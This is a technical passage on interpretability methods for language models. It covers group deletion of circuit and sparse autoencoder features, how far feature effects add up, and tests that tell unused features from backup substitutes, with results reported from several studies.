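Choosing nodes one at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, both features have an indirect effect of zero, so a threshold would exclude both. Integrated gradients partly avoids this when all the features in a layer change together, but it could still miss substitutes in different layers. The tests on the whole group would then reveal the omission, because the circuit would do badly without the two features and the rest of the model would do well with them.

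Deleting a group also needs a control, because removing many parts can harm a model in general ways. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks with random sets that had the same number and kinds of components. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually mattered more than the random sets, but they were hardly specific to their task. Deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a different method. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but the circuit for a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features don't solve either problem.

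Marks and colleagues also used group deletion to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it relied heavily on gender. A person picked out the features in its circuit that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers deleted them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The features' labels were therefore a good guide to the group's effect on this classifier, though not necessarily to each feature's effect or to the group's effect on the model's text.

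### How far the effects add up

If features often act as substitutes or depend on each other, adding up their separate effects should poorly predict the effect of deleting them together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this error in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one position, deleted random subsets of them and recorded the output. They fitted an additive model, which gives each feature a fixed effect, to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Then they added a term to the model for every pair of features.

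For both the maximum and the minimum of two features, the best additive model over the four possible subsets gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and leaves a third of the variance unexplained. The pair term accounts for the rest, and it is −1 for the maximum, because the features duplicate each other, and +1 for the minimum, because both are required.

The additive model usually did well on real features. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2% of the variance unexplained on a typical prompt, compared with 12% when the researchers replaced the features with random mixtures of the same features' contributions. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the additive model's ranking of subsets correlated with the true ranking at 0.978 on average, and adding the pair terms raised this to 0.996.

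Single deletions may still not measure the right thing. The fitted effect of a feature is an average over subsets in which about half of the other 15 features are missing, whereas a single deletion leaves all 15 in place. For the maximum, the fitted effect is 0.5 and the effect of a single deletion is 0. The experiment also can't detect substitutes outside the chosen 16 features. If each of the 16 had a perfect substitute elsewhere, deleting any combination of them would have no effect.

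The effects of amplified features were much less additive. Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with combinations of 16 features that Cho, Wu and Koshiyama had selected for CorrSteer. On MMLU-Pro, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding the pair terms lowered this to 39%. The size of the edits may be part of the reason, since removing only half of each feature's contribution in the deletion experiments made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings.

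Geneformer, a biological model, showed more redundancy. Kendiukhov reports that deleting two features from the same biological pathway had less effect than the sum of the separate deletions in all 20 pairs tested. The median ratio of the joint effect to the sum was 0.74. Features from the same pathway are likely to overlap, so random pairs might give a ratio closer to 1.

An autoencoder can also include interactions between features. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of feature activations to the decoder, so that features for "coffee" and "star" can together represent Starbucks. This changes what a pair of features adds to the residual stream, but later layers may still combine features in ways that the decoder doesn't model.

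### Unused or replaceable?

Deleting a feature may change nothing because the model doesn't use it or because something else takes its place. Suppose two features have activations $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. One model outputs $a$, so $b$ is unused. Another outputs $\max(a, b)$, so $b$ is a backup. Both models output 2, the gradient for $b$ is zero in both, and deleting only $b$ changes neither output. But if $a$ has already been deleted, deleting $b$ lowers the second model's output from 1 to 0, while the first model's output stays at 0.

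Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. A component's activation, gradient and single-deletion effect in the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant part. Their test therefore measures how much the effect of deleting a component grows once a chosen group is missing:

$$\text{growth} = (\text{effect of deletion without the group}) - (\text{effect of deletion with the group})$$

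In the example, the growth is 1 for the backup and 0 for the unused feature.

This test ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time when applied to the heads for the name task, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on deleting the right group. When Gong and colleagues deleted other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. On a wider range of tasks, the test's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

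The right experiment for a sparse autoencoder feature depends on where its substitute might be. If later layers might compensate, researchers can delete the feature while holding those layers at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. If other features in the same layer might compensate, researchers have to delete them too. Holding them fixed would reveal nothing, because deleting the first feature doesn't change them. For example, Menon and colleagues could have deleted their feature for unfinished arithmetic expressions together with others that track the same count.

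When a feature's substitute is in the SAE error, a different edit may reach it: removing everything along the feature's direction from the residual stream, instead of only the feature's recorded activation. This would also remove any part of the feature left in the error, but it can damage other features. In the toy case from the beginning, the directions of A and B have a cosine of 0.6, so removing everything along B also removes part of A.

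A positive result from these experiments is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If deleting a feature starts to matter once another is gone, and matched random deletions don't have the same effect, the model can use the feature. If it still doesn't matter, the experimenter may not have deleted its substitute. With 300 active features there are 44,850 possible pairs, and a substitute may consist of many features. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for substitutes in four models. After removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, the researchers ran the same search on what was left and found almost nothing that could do the task, though they note that a larger, more diffuse backup could still exist.
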